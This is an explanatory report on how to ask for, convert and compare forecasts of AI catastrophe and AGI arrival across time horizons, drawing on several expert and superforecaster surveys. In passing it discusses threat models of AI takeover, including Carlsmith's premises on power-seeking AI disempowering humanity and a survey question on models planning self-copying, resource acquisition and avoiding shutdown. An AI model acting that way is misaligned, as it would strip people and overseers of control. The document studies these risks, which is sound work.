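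Asking about several dates can also reveal a disagreement that a single date would hide. The XPT asked forecasters how likely Nick Bostrom was to affirm by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the superforecasters' figures for the two later dates as 20.5% and 74.8%. The tournament's experts from all fields, of whom only 12 to 15 answered, gave 45.5% and 85%. The experts thought AGI by 2050 more than twice as likely as the superforecasters did, but someone who saw only the figures for 2100 would conclude that the two groups largely agreed.

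Some respondents make mistakes even when they see the dates side by side. In the 2023 survey, 196 respondents gave at least one set of cumulative probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible. Seven of them gave probabilities for the three dates that added up to 100%, probably because they read "within 10 years, 20 years and 50 years" as three separate periods and divided the total among them. Others entered a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years. Grace and colleagues removed the falling probabilities and converted the calendar years. Wording the question as "at any time between today and 31 December 2050" makes both mistakes less likely.

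### Probabilities for years that no question mentioned

Many published forecasts are for years that no respondent was asked about. The 2023 survey collected three year-probability pairs from each person for each milestone. To combine the two question formats, the analysts had to turn each set of three into a curve with a probability for every year. They used gamma curves, which are rising curves whose shape depends on two adjustable numbers. They then averaged everyone's curves and read the dates off the average curve.

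A curve fitted to a respondent's answers cannot be far off between the dates in the question, but it can be beyond the last one. Suppose a respondent gives human-level AI a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40, which are the median answers in the fixed-years format. Her probability for year 30 must lie between 30% and 50%, but her probability for year 100 could be anything from 50% upwards. It is 50% if she thinks human-level AI will arrive within 40 years or never, and about 82% if the hazard rate stays as it was between years 20 and 40. If human-level AI has a 20% chance of leading at once to catastrophe, her risk for the century is 10% or 16% respectively. Her three answers are consistent with both, so the estimate depends on which curve the analyst chooses.

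Gamma curves always rise to 100% eventually. Zhang and colleagues, who also used them, note that some respondents may think human-level AI will never exist, and advise readers to keep this in mind when looking at dates far in the future. The 2116 date for all occupations illustrates the problem. In the fixed-years format, the last date that respondents considered was 2073, and their median probability for it was 10%. For half the sample, the curves therefore supplied everything about the following 43 years, including the assumption that full automation would eventually come.

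A gamma curve can also miss the answers people gave, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit two points exactly but usually not three. In one example from Adamczewski, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. The method allowed this because it measured errors as plain differences in probability, so a ten-point gap counts the same near certainty as near 50%. Here, the gap changed the chance of the event not happening by then from one in ten to one in several thousand. Adamczewski informally estimates that the method fitted more than 15% of the responses extremely badly.

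The average forecast hardly moved when Adamczewski switched to curves that pass through all three points. The choice between a mean and a median mattered much more. For 2080 and 2100, the fitted curves for all occupations cluster near 0% and near 100%, so a mean in the middle describes almost nobody's view. His own summary, which combines tasks and occupations and uses medians, gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He notes that no expert directly answered a question about either year.

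It is hard to merge question formats or compare surveys from different years without fitting curves. But anyone who knows in advance which date a report will quote can ask about that date directly.

### A model question set

Four questions are enough to cover the main kinds of horizon and to check whether each person's answers are consistent. The questions need to share definitions of AGI and AI catastrophe and to state the date on which the panel answers. The right-hand column shows how the imagined analyst introduced earlier would answer.

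| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe at any time between today and 31 December 2030? | 3% |
| 2. What is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe at any time between today and 31 December 2100? | 17% |
| 3. (a) What is the probability that AGI ever arrives? (b) If it does, what is the probability that AI ever causes a catastrophe? | (a) 95%, (b) 20% |
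| 4. What is the probability that AI ever causes a catastrophe, with no end date? | 19% |

The organiser should run the following checks on each person's answers, since group averages can hide individual contradictions.

1. The answers to questions 1, 2 and 4 must never fall. Hers rise from 3% to 17% to 19%.
2. The differences between them should match what the person believes. Hers put 14 points between 2031 and 2100 and 2 points after 2100. Someone who answers 5% to all three is claiming that AI will pose no further risk after 2030. The organiser should ask whether they mean that, because it is the likeliest sign that they overlooked the dates.
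3. The answer to question 4 must be at least as large as 3(a) multiplied by 3(b). In her case 95% × 20% = 19%, which leaves no risk from AI without AGI, as she believes. Any excess is the risk in futures where AGI never arrives, so it cannot be larger than the chance of those futures, which she puts at 5%.
4. A follow-up in the fixed-probabilities format should agree with the dates. Asked when the cumulative risk will reach 10%, she must name a year after 2030 and no later than 2100.

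The 2023 survey does badly on the third check. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average they gave 9% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The extinction question with no end date did not make that assumption, yet its mean was 16.2%. Taken literally, the two averages imply that AI is more dangerous if it never reaches human level. The wording may explain part of this, because dividing 100% among five outcomes could lower the figure for the worst one, and some people might class permanent disempowerment as only "on balance bad". Both questions had a median of 5%, so the conflict appears only in the means.

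When an answer fails a check, the organiser can show the person the arithmetic, let them revise and keep both versions. This is probably worth the trouble. Mellers and colleagues cite studies that first tested forecasters for logical consistency, then gave more weight to those who did well. In some cases, this made the group's forecasts over 30% more accurate than a simple average. However, other research has mostly found only a weak link between consistency and accuracy, and a person who answers 0% to all the questions about catastrophe passes every check above.

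Short horizons also pose a problem because the probabilities can be very small. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment where college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of other unlikely events. AI Impacts adds that those participants answered in the form "1 in X", and that it knows of no other study with the same result. Until someone repeats the experiment, it makes sense to let respondents answer in fractions of a percent and to show all of them the same examples or none.

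Before the survey, the organiser can have a few people talk aloud as they answer, a method AI Impacts has used. If they discuss how dangerous AI is but never mention 2030, the date needs more emphasis. In a large survey, it is also worth giving a random tenth of respondents only question 2. If their answers differ much from everyone else's, seeing the other horizons has changed the forecast for 2100, and the organiser should publish both figures.

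## Converting an estimate from one horizon to another

Published estimates often don't cover the period a reader needs. An official planning for the next ten years may find only an estimate of the risk by 2100. Someone comparing two experts may have a fixed-date estimate from one and a conditional estimate from the other. Converting an estimate to another horizon takes little arithmetic, but it requires knowing or assuming how the risk is spread over time.

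### Assuming the same risk every year

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate never changes. In that case:

P(*T*) = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ

If the hazard rate is a constant *h* per year, the chance of getting through one year without a catastrophe is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *T* years in a row is (1 − *h*)^*T*. The cumulative probability of a catastrophe within *T* years is therefore P(*T*) = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. Solving for *h* converts a published estimate to a yearly rate, *h* = 1 − (1 − P(*T*))^(1/*T*).

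The median answer in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. About 74 years remained, so the constant annual risk *h* is 1 − 0.75^(1/74), or about 0.39%. Over ten years, this compounds to 3.8%.

Dividing 25% by 74 would have given 0.34% a year, which is close enough for most purposes. The shortcut becomes less accurate as the probability rises. For a 75% risk over the same period, division gives 1.0% a year, but the correct rate is 1.9%.

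*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), an economic model of rules for slowing AI development, uses an equivalent method that also works when the hazard rate changes. It adds up the hazard rates for all the periods to get a cumulative hazard, *H*. The cumulative probability, *P*, is then 1 − e^(−*H*), where e is about 2.718. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11%. In the other direction, *H* = −ln(1 − *P*), where ln is the natural logarithm. A 25% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.288, which an analyst can divide among the years in any proportions.

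Over very long periods, a change that looks tiny as a cumulative probability can require a very large fall in the rate of risk. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the constant-rate formula to centuries instead of years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving another billion years, the risk per century must stay below about two in a million. Several estimates he cites for the present century are between 15% and 20%.

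### When most of the danger falls in a short time

A constant rate suits a state risk, such as an asteroid strike, but can be badly wrong for a transition risk. A 25% risk by 2100 is compatible with a ten-year risk anywhere from zero, if all the danger comes later, to 25%, if it all comes in the next ten years. The 3.8% figure assumes that the danger is spread evenly, which is hard to reconcile with the survey's median date for AGI, 2033.

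Gan's paper includes a more extreme case, based on a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In this scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The chance that humans irreversibly lose control over that period is 75%. At a constant hazard rate, the risk in the first 15 months would be 69%. But *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which also starts from 75%, puts three-quarters of the cumulative hazard in the last three months, when capabilities rise fastest. If the hazard in the 18-month scenario is distributed the same way, the risk in the first 15 months is 29%.

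Gan divides the hazard into a state part, which builds up with time, and a step part, which depends only on how far capabilities advance. If companies took longer to make the same progress, say 36 months, the state hazard would keep adding up over the extra months, while the step hazard would stay the same, ignoring any safety research done in that time. An analyst can therefore convert the state part between horizons using elapsed time alone, but converting the step part requires a forecast of how far AI will have advanced by each date.

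Estimates for several dates make it possible to test the constant-rate assumption. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for two scenarios. By 2030, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid scenario, and is still only a capable assistant in the slow one. The yearly rates below follow from those medians if each date means the end of the year.

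| Scenario | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 | Yearly rate to 2030 | Yearly rate, 2031–2050 | Yearly rate, 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |

The constant rate works better here than one might expect. Applied to the 10% for 2100, it gives 0.6% by 2030 and 3.4% by 2050, compared with the experts' medians of 1% and 5%. A pure transition risk would have spiked around 2030 in the rapid scenario, then fallen sharply. Perhaps the experts had misuse in mind, or expected a long delay between powerful AI and mass death. Or individual experts may expect a spike, but at such different times that the medians smooth it out.

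### Starting from the arrival of AGI

An analyst who thinks the danger depends on AGI can do better by forecasting its arrival first. The *arrival model* needs three things for each year *t* in which AGI might arrive:

- *a*(*t*), the chance that AGI arrives in that year;
- *r*(*t*), the chance that it ever causes a catastrophe if it arrives then;
- *d*(*T* − *t*), the chance that the catastrophe, if one is coming, has happened by the end date *T*.

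Multiply the three together for each year and add up the results:

P(by *T*) = sum of *a*(*t*) × *r*(*t*) × *d*(*T* − *t*), for every year *t* up to *T*

In this model, the imagined analyst's 3% for 2030 is 25% × 20% × 60%, where 60% is the share of eventual catastrophes she expects to happen by 2030. An open-ended estimate has no deadline, so the last factor is always 1.

Few forecasters publish the model's inputs, but Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, did so on 15 September 2022. In *Forecasting thread* (2022), he gave the chance that AGI would arrive in each of five periods and the risk of existential catastrophe if it arrived then. The last two columns below come from multiplying and adding his figures.

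| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival | Risk if it arrives then | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% | 5.45% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% | 20.85% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 33.35% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% | 50.45% |

If catastrophe follows AGI immediately, his view implies a risk of about 5% by 2030, 21% by 2040, 33% by 2060 and 50% ever, which matches the estimate of about 50% he started from. Each date means the start of the year.

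To explain why his risk estimates fall only slowly with later arrival, he divided his 50% chance of success into three groups of worlds. He gave 10 percentage points to worlds where alignment turns out not to be that hard, 20 to worlds where people solve it mainly through hard technical work, and 20 to worlds where governance slows AI down enough for that work to succeed. He thought extra time mattered little in the first group, probably helped in the second, and helped only slightly in the third, because a later race might include developers with no concern for alignment.

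The arrival chances add up to 100%, which implies that AGI will eventually arrive. If 5 of the last 38 percentage points are instead the chance that AGI never arrives, the open-ended risk falls by about two points, to 48%. The totals for earlier horizons don't change.

### Adding a delay

Catastrophe may not immediately follow AGI, which might first have to improve into superintelligence or spread through the economy until people depend on it. Estimates of the time from AGI to superintelligence vary widely. In a companion question to Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on…* (2022), forecasters put the gap between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligent AI at 28.7 months. In a 2014 survey that McAleese cites, the median expert gave superintelligence only a 10% chance of following human-level AI within two years and a 75% chance within thirty.

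The next table applies each delay to Lifland's forecast. This assumes that arrivals are spread evenly within each of his periods and that the harm occurs as soon as superintelligence arrives. For the long delay, the cumulative probability reaches 50% after 15 years and 75% after 30, which is close to the survey's answers.

| Catastrophe by the start of | No delay | 28.7 months | Long delay |
|---|---|---|---|
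| 2030 | 5% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 2040 | 21% | 17% | 6% |
| 2060 | 33% | 32% | 19% |
| Ever | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With the long delay, the risk by 2030 is about an eighth of what it is with immediate harm, though the total risk is the same. More than 60% of the risk falls after 2060, compared with about a third without the delay. If a forecaster publishes a conditional estimate without specifying the delay, readers can therefore infer almost nothing about the near-term risk.

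### Changing one part of the model at a time

The Metaculus question also asked for the risk in each arrival period, and its forecasters expected later AGI to be much safer. They put the risk at 50% for arrival before 2030, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059 and 15% for 2060 to 2099. Combining these figures with Lifland's arrival chances, and assuming no delay, gives a risk of 4.5% by 2030, close to his own 5%. But the open-ended total is 22% instead of 50%, if the last Metaculus figure is applied to all arrivals after 2060. Two people can therefore agree on when AGI will arrive, and nearly agree on the risk by 2030, while one expects more than twice as much risk overall.

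The opposite happens when only the arrival dates change. Lifland's 2022 figures put the 50% point for AGI at about 2050. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* mentions that his median later moved to around 2031. In early 2026, his forecast for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved earlier by more than a year, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

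Suppose someone keeps the 2022 risks but gives AGI a 45% chance of arriving before 2030, 40% in the 2030s, 10% between 2040 and 2060, and 5% later, which puts the median arrival date in 2031. With no delay, the risk by 2030 rises from 5% to 27%, while the open-ended risk rises only from 50% to 56%. Expecting AGI sooner mostly changes when the danger is expected, unless it also changes how dangerous AGI is expected to be. Lifland may well have changed his mind about that too, so these are not his current estimates.

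### Removing the date from an estimate

Some estimates contain an arrival forecast that a reader can separate from the rest. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It breaks the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The first concerns what it calls APS systems, which make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or persuasion.

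| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, building APS systems is possible and financially feasible | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great harm, say over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
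| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. He chose 2070 as a reminder that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see whether the claims were right. He noted that his main arguments do not depend on the systems arriving within a particular period.

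The date enters mainly through the first premise. Multiplying the probabilities of the other premises gives the risk if APS systems are feasible by 2070, which is 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 7.9%. A reader who gives APS systems an 85% chance of being feasible by 2100 would get 0.85 × 7.9%, or about 6.7%, for that date.

Starting from a 5.1% risk over the roughly 50 years to 2070, the constant-rate formula gives about 8% by 2100 and 13% by 2150. But if the other five probabilities stay the same, Carlsmith's product can't exceed 7.9%, even if APS systems are certain to arrive. The results differ because the constant-rate formula adds risk every year, while Carlsmith's product stops rising once arrival is certain.

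Removing the first premise still leaves a deadline, because the great harm and the loss of power also have to happen by 2070. Systems that arrive in 2068 would have hardly any time to cause them. Without the deadline, premises 4 and 5 would be more likely. Premise 3 might be less likely for systems that arrive late, because researchers would have had longer to work on alignment. Carlsmith expected that choosing a later date, or assuming that sufficiently advanced systems exist, would raise his figures overall.

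In May 2022 he raised his estimate for 2070 to more than 10%. He did not publish new probabilities for the six premises, but even certainty about the first would raise their product only to 8%. He had originally been willing to add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises, which would bring the total to about 10% at most. So expecting the systems to arrive earlier can hardly explain the increase by itself, and he probably also came to think that they would be more dangerous.

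The decimals in these conversions help check the arithmetic, but the estimate itself is much less precise. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

### Medians that assume the event will happen

Surveys sometimes ask how likely an event is, and then ask when it will happen *if* it happens. People often repeat the second answer as if it were the whole forecast. In April and May 2026, for example, LEAP asked how likely it was that more than half of its panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year that would happen if it did. Its definition of AGI required a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation,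 at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it did happen by then, the chance was 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80%, to include the futures in which it doesn't happen before 2100, gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

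| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%, so "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050" would be wrong. The overall chance by 2065 is 60%, and a straight line between the two figures reaches 50% in about 2057. The true date would be slightly earlier if the yearly chance falls over that period.

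The same correction can matter more when the event is less likely. In the survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If such an event occurred, the experts gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. The overall chance by 2035 is therefore 62% × 50%, or 31%, so a headline saying that the experts expect a major AI disaster by then would overstate their forecast. If the remaining half of the conditional probability is spread evenly between 2035 and 2050, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2044.

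Both calculations multiply medians that may come from different people, so the result can be far from the experts' median estimate for the earlier date. Suppose three experts give AGI an 80%, 20% and 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If it does arrive by then, they give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, respectively, that it arrives by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two estimates gives overall chances for 2050 of 8%, 10% and 81%, with a median of 10%.

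An analyst who has the individual answers should multiply each person's two answers and then take the median. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar to estimate how much of the total risk of global catastrophe comes from AI. It calculated the share for each respondent and then reported the median, which was 67% under rapid AI progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. An analyst who doesn't have the individual answers can use 2057 as a reasonable approximation for AGI, but it isn't the date the median expert would have given.

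### Errors to look for

Several other mistakes can produce a plausible but wrong figure.

1. Counting the arrival of AGI twice. Someone who multiplies Carlsmith's 5% by the 65% chance of APS systems gets about 3%, but the 5% already includes the 65%.
2. Taking arrival chances from one definition of AGI and risks from another. A reader asked Lifland which definition he was using, and the thread contains no reply. LEAP's definition requires a commercial product, so a dangerous system inside a company could exist well before LEAP's panelists agree that AGI has arrived.
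3. Confusing the start and the end of a year. Moving Lifland's deadline from the first day of 2030 to the last raises his implied risk from 5.5% to 7%, if harm is immediate.
4. Subtracting two cumulative figures and treating the result as the risk for people who reach the later period. In the 18-month scenario, the risk rises from 29% after 15 months to 75% at the end. The last three months account for 46 points, but anyone who gets that far without a catastrophe faces a 65% chance of one, because the 46 points now come out of the 71% of futures that remain.
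5. Trying to get a yearly rate from an open-ended estimate. No constant rate levels off at "a 19% chance of ever", so this conversion needs an arrival model.
6. Forgetting harm from AI that falls short of AGI. The arrival model leaves it out. In LEAP's slow scenario, where AI is still only an assistant in 2030, the median expert gave a 0.08% risk of catastrophe by then. That is small, but it is not zero.

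### Other catastrophes that could come first

All the formulas so far treat AI as the only thing that could end humanity. A nuclear war that wiped everyone out in 2050 would also rule out an AI catastrophe in 2070. Neglecting this background risk is one of the three mistakes Thorstad identifies, and his example is a calculation of the value of preventing engineered pandemics. Preventing one kind of catastrophe saves fewer future lives if another kind is likely to follow.

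Other extinction risks have little effect on most conversions. Suppose AI has a 25% chance of causing extinction by 2100 if nothing else does, and everything else together has a 10% chance if AI doesn't. The chance of extinction from any cause is then 1 − 0.75 × 0.90 = 32.5%. If both hazard rates are constant, AI accounts for 73% of the cumulative hazard, so the chance that AI causes extinction before anything else does is 73% of 32.5%, or about 24%. Ignoring the other dangers would overstate the risk from AI by about one percentage point.

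Over an unlimited period the difference is much larger. If both rates continued forever, extinction from some cause would be certain, and AI would be that cause in 73% of futures. Applying the constant-rate formula to AI alone would give 100%.

Before making this correction, an analyst needs to check whether the forecaster has already made it. Some forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive assuming that no earlier catastrophe prevents it, while others have already lowered their figures to allow for one. Lowering those figures again would count the same disasters twice.

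## Comparing published estimates that use different horizons

The imagined analyst's two estimates, a 3% risk of AI catastrophe by 2030 and a 17% risk by 2100, could come from two forecasters who agree completely. But if one forecaster said 17% by 2030 and the other said 3% by 2100, they would disagree, because any catastrophe that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2100. So when two estimates are for the same outcome under the same conditions, and the one with the longer horizon is lower, the horizon can't explain the difference.

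If the estimate with the longer horizon also gives the higher probability, a reader can't tell whether the two estimates conflict without knowing how the risk in each is spread over time. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects that collected this information from people with very different views of AI.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned forecasters

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants, as they describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers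 expected them to say more than 10%. For eight weeks both groups read background material, argued on a forum and in video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100 and lasting at least a million years, in which fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy produces under $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Both groups forecast the same outcome by the same date, so the gap between them reflects a real disagreement about the risk.

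At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over longer periods. These included extinction, a fall in population to below half its 2023 level, and a fall in the median country's well-being score to below 4 out of 10, from about 5.7 in 2020–2022. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of these in the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

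The organisers changed the outcome as well as the horizon, so we can't conclude from this comparison that the groups agree about how dangerous AI is and differ only about when the danger will come. With the report's other forecasts, we can change one at a time.

| Outcome and horizon | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
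| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the wider set, before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the wider set, within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

From the first row to the third, the outcome widens but the date stays the same, which cuts the ratio between the groups' estimates by a factor of 36. Lengthening the horizon then cuts it by another factor of 3.5. By this measure, most of the apparent agreement comes from the change of outcome. In percentage points, the gap grows from 20 to 27 when the outcome widens and shrinks only when the horizon lengthens, so the apparent agreement comes from the longer horizon. The ratio is more useful for deciding whether a risk is small enough to ignore, and the gap in points is more useful for calculating expected losses. Anyone who writes that a longer horizon brought the two sides together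 should say which measure they are using.

The two groups may also have had different outcomes in mind. The survey broke down the risk before 2100 by type. The medians for the three ways in which AI might cause extinction (deliberate human use, the AI's own intent, or accident) add up to 15.5% for the concerned group and 0.06% for the sceptics, while the medians for outcomes that people survive add up to 8% and 7.5%. So almost all of the sceptics' 7.6% comes from outcomes short of extinction, on which the two groups already agreed for the period before 2100.

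If extinction made up the same share of the sceptics' forecast over the next 1,000 years as it did up to 2100, it would account for only about 0.2 percentage points of their 30%. That share could well change, since one sceptic reported a very different view of the risk in the three centuries after this one. The survey asked separately about extinction only up to 2100, so nobody knows whether the groups would agree about it over 1,000 years.

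### When each group expects the harm

For the wider set of outcomes, the survey also split the 1,000 years into periods.

| When one of the wider set occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

These are medians, so the columns need not add up to 100%. The sceptics' three periods add up to about 40%, but their answer for the whole 1,000 years implies 30%. The gap between the groups over 1,000 years is either ten points or almost nothing, depending on which figure a reader uses.

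The sceptics' forecasts imply more risk after 2100 than the concerned group's do. If none of these outcomes has happened by then, the implied risk for the following century is about 5% for the concerned group and 13% for the sceptics. After 2200, it is about 0.2% per century for the concerned group and 3.5% for the sceptics. The concerned group seems to be describing a transition risk concentrated in this century, while the sceptics' view is closer to a state risk that continues for centuries.

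The median sceptic gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, compared with 88% for the concerned group, so this difference doesn't come from when they expect it. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The groups differed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never".

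The sceptics expected such a long delay because some important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and robots might lag behind software. They also thought society might choose not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, while the concerned group gave 4%.

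Differences over the near future explained little of the disagreement. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions, most of which would be settled by 2030, whose answers might change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, who began 22.7 points apart, a "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 points and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. Given how likely the pair thought each answer was, they could expect learning it to close only about 5% of their disagreement. People whose forecasts for 2030 prove equally accurate could therefore still disagree widely about 2100.

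These estimates come from 22 people whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so the medians don't represent AI experts or superforecasters in general. Summaries easily lose such details. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, first gives the XPT's figures for extinction by 2100, 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. It then says that even sceptics saw a 30% chance of "catastrophic AI outcomes" over 1,000 years. The 30% comes from a different and much smaller group and covers outcomes that the 0.38% leaves out, but a reader could easily think that extending the horizon had raised the same people's estimate from 0.38% to 30%.

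### How the 2022 tournament's forecasters spread the risk

Forecasters in the XPT estimated the probability of the same outcomes by three dates, so it shows the effect of the horizon more directly. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the medians for about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters. The tournament defined a catastrophe as AI killing more than 10% of people within five years, and its definition of extinction included any fall in population to below 5,000.

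| By the end of | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of extinction risk is 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, 37 times by 2050 and 8 times by 2100. A journalist could accurately report any of these ratios as the size of the disagreement. Dividing each group's risk for each period by its own total for 2100 helps show how much of the disagreement is about timing.

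| Share of the risk to 2100 that falls in | To 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, experts | 3% | 39% | 58% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.5% | 34% | 66% |
| Extinction, experts | 0.7% | 36% | 63% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.03% | 8% | 92% |

For catastrophe, the two groups spread the risk over the years after 2030 in much the same way. They disagree mainly about its size, and the ratio between their estimates is about 7 with a 2050 horizon and about 6 with a 2100 horizon. They disagree more about the timing of extinction. The superforecasters put nearly all of their extinction risk in the second half of the century, and their implied yearly risk is almost five times higher after 2050 than in the two decades before. The experts' yearly risk falls slightly after 2050. Extending the horizon beyond 2100 would therefore probably raise the superforecasters'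 extinction estimate by a larger proportion than the experts'.

A survey after the tournament supports this. Participants assumed that AGI had arrived by 2070, and estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. With the extra century, the superforecasters' median rose from 1% to 3% and the experts' from 6% to 7%, so the experts' median fell from 6 times the superforecasters' to a little over twice. Unlike in the adversarial collaboration, the outcome was the same at both horizons. However, Hadshar labels the answers as extinction risk from AI, but the question as she quotes it does not say that AI has to be the cause, so some of the increase may come from a further century of nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

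The same survey suggests that the groups disagreed mostly about what would happen after AGI arrived, and that their different expectations about its arrival explain only a little of the gap. Without assuming AGI by 2070, the experts who answered had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2% and the superforecasters had put it at 0.225%, a ratio of about 9. With that assumption, the ratio fell only to 6.

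The horizon also affected how the organisers rewarded accuracy. They could score forecasts for 2030 against events, but for later dates they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who saw a high risk from AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. The paper suggests that some participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when they were unlikely to be shown wrong. This may be part of the explanation, but the same pattern would appear if those participants expected dangerous AI to arrive after 2030.

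Even estimates with the same end date can be hard to compare. In the comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a reader asked why the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100, when the tournament's superforecasters gave 2.13% for an AI catastrophe. Samotsvety's figure was conditional on no other catastrophe coming before advanced AI, and a takeover could kill fewer than the 10% of people required for a catastrophe in the tournament. Another commenter replied that the gap is probably large enough to show a real disagreement, but that the size of the disagreement is hard to determine. That seems right, and adjusting the dates would not make the estimates easier to compare.

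### Six personal estimates

Individual researchers' estimates vary even more in what they cover. The table lists six, three of them from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026.

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Condition | Date stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
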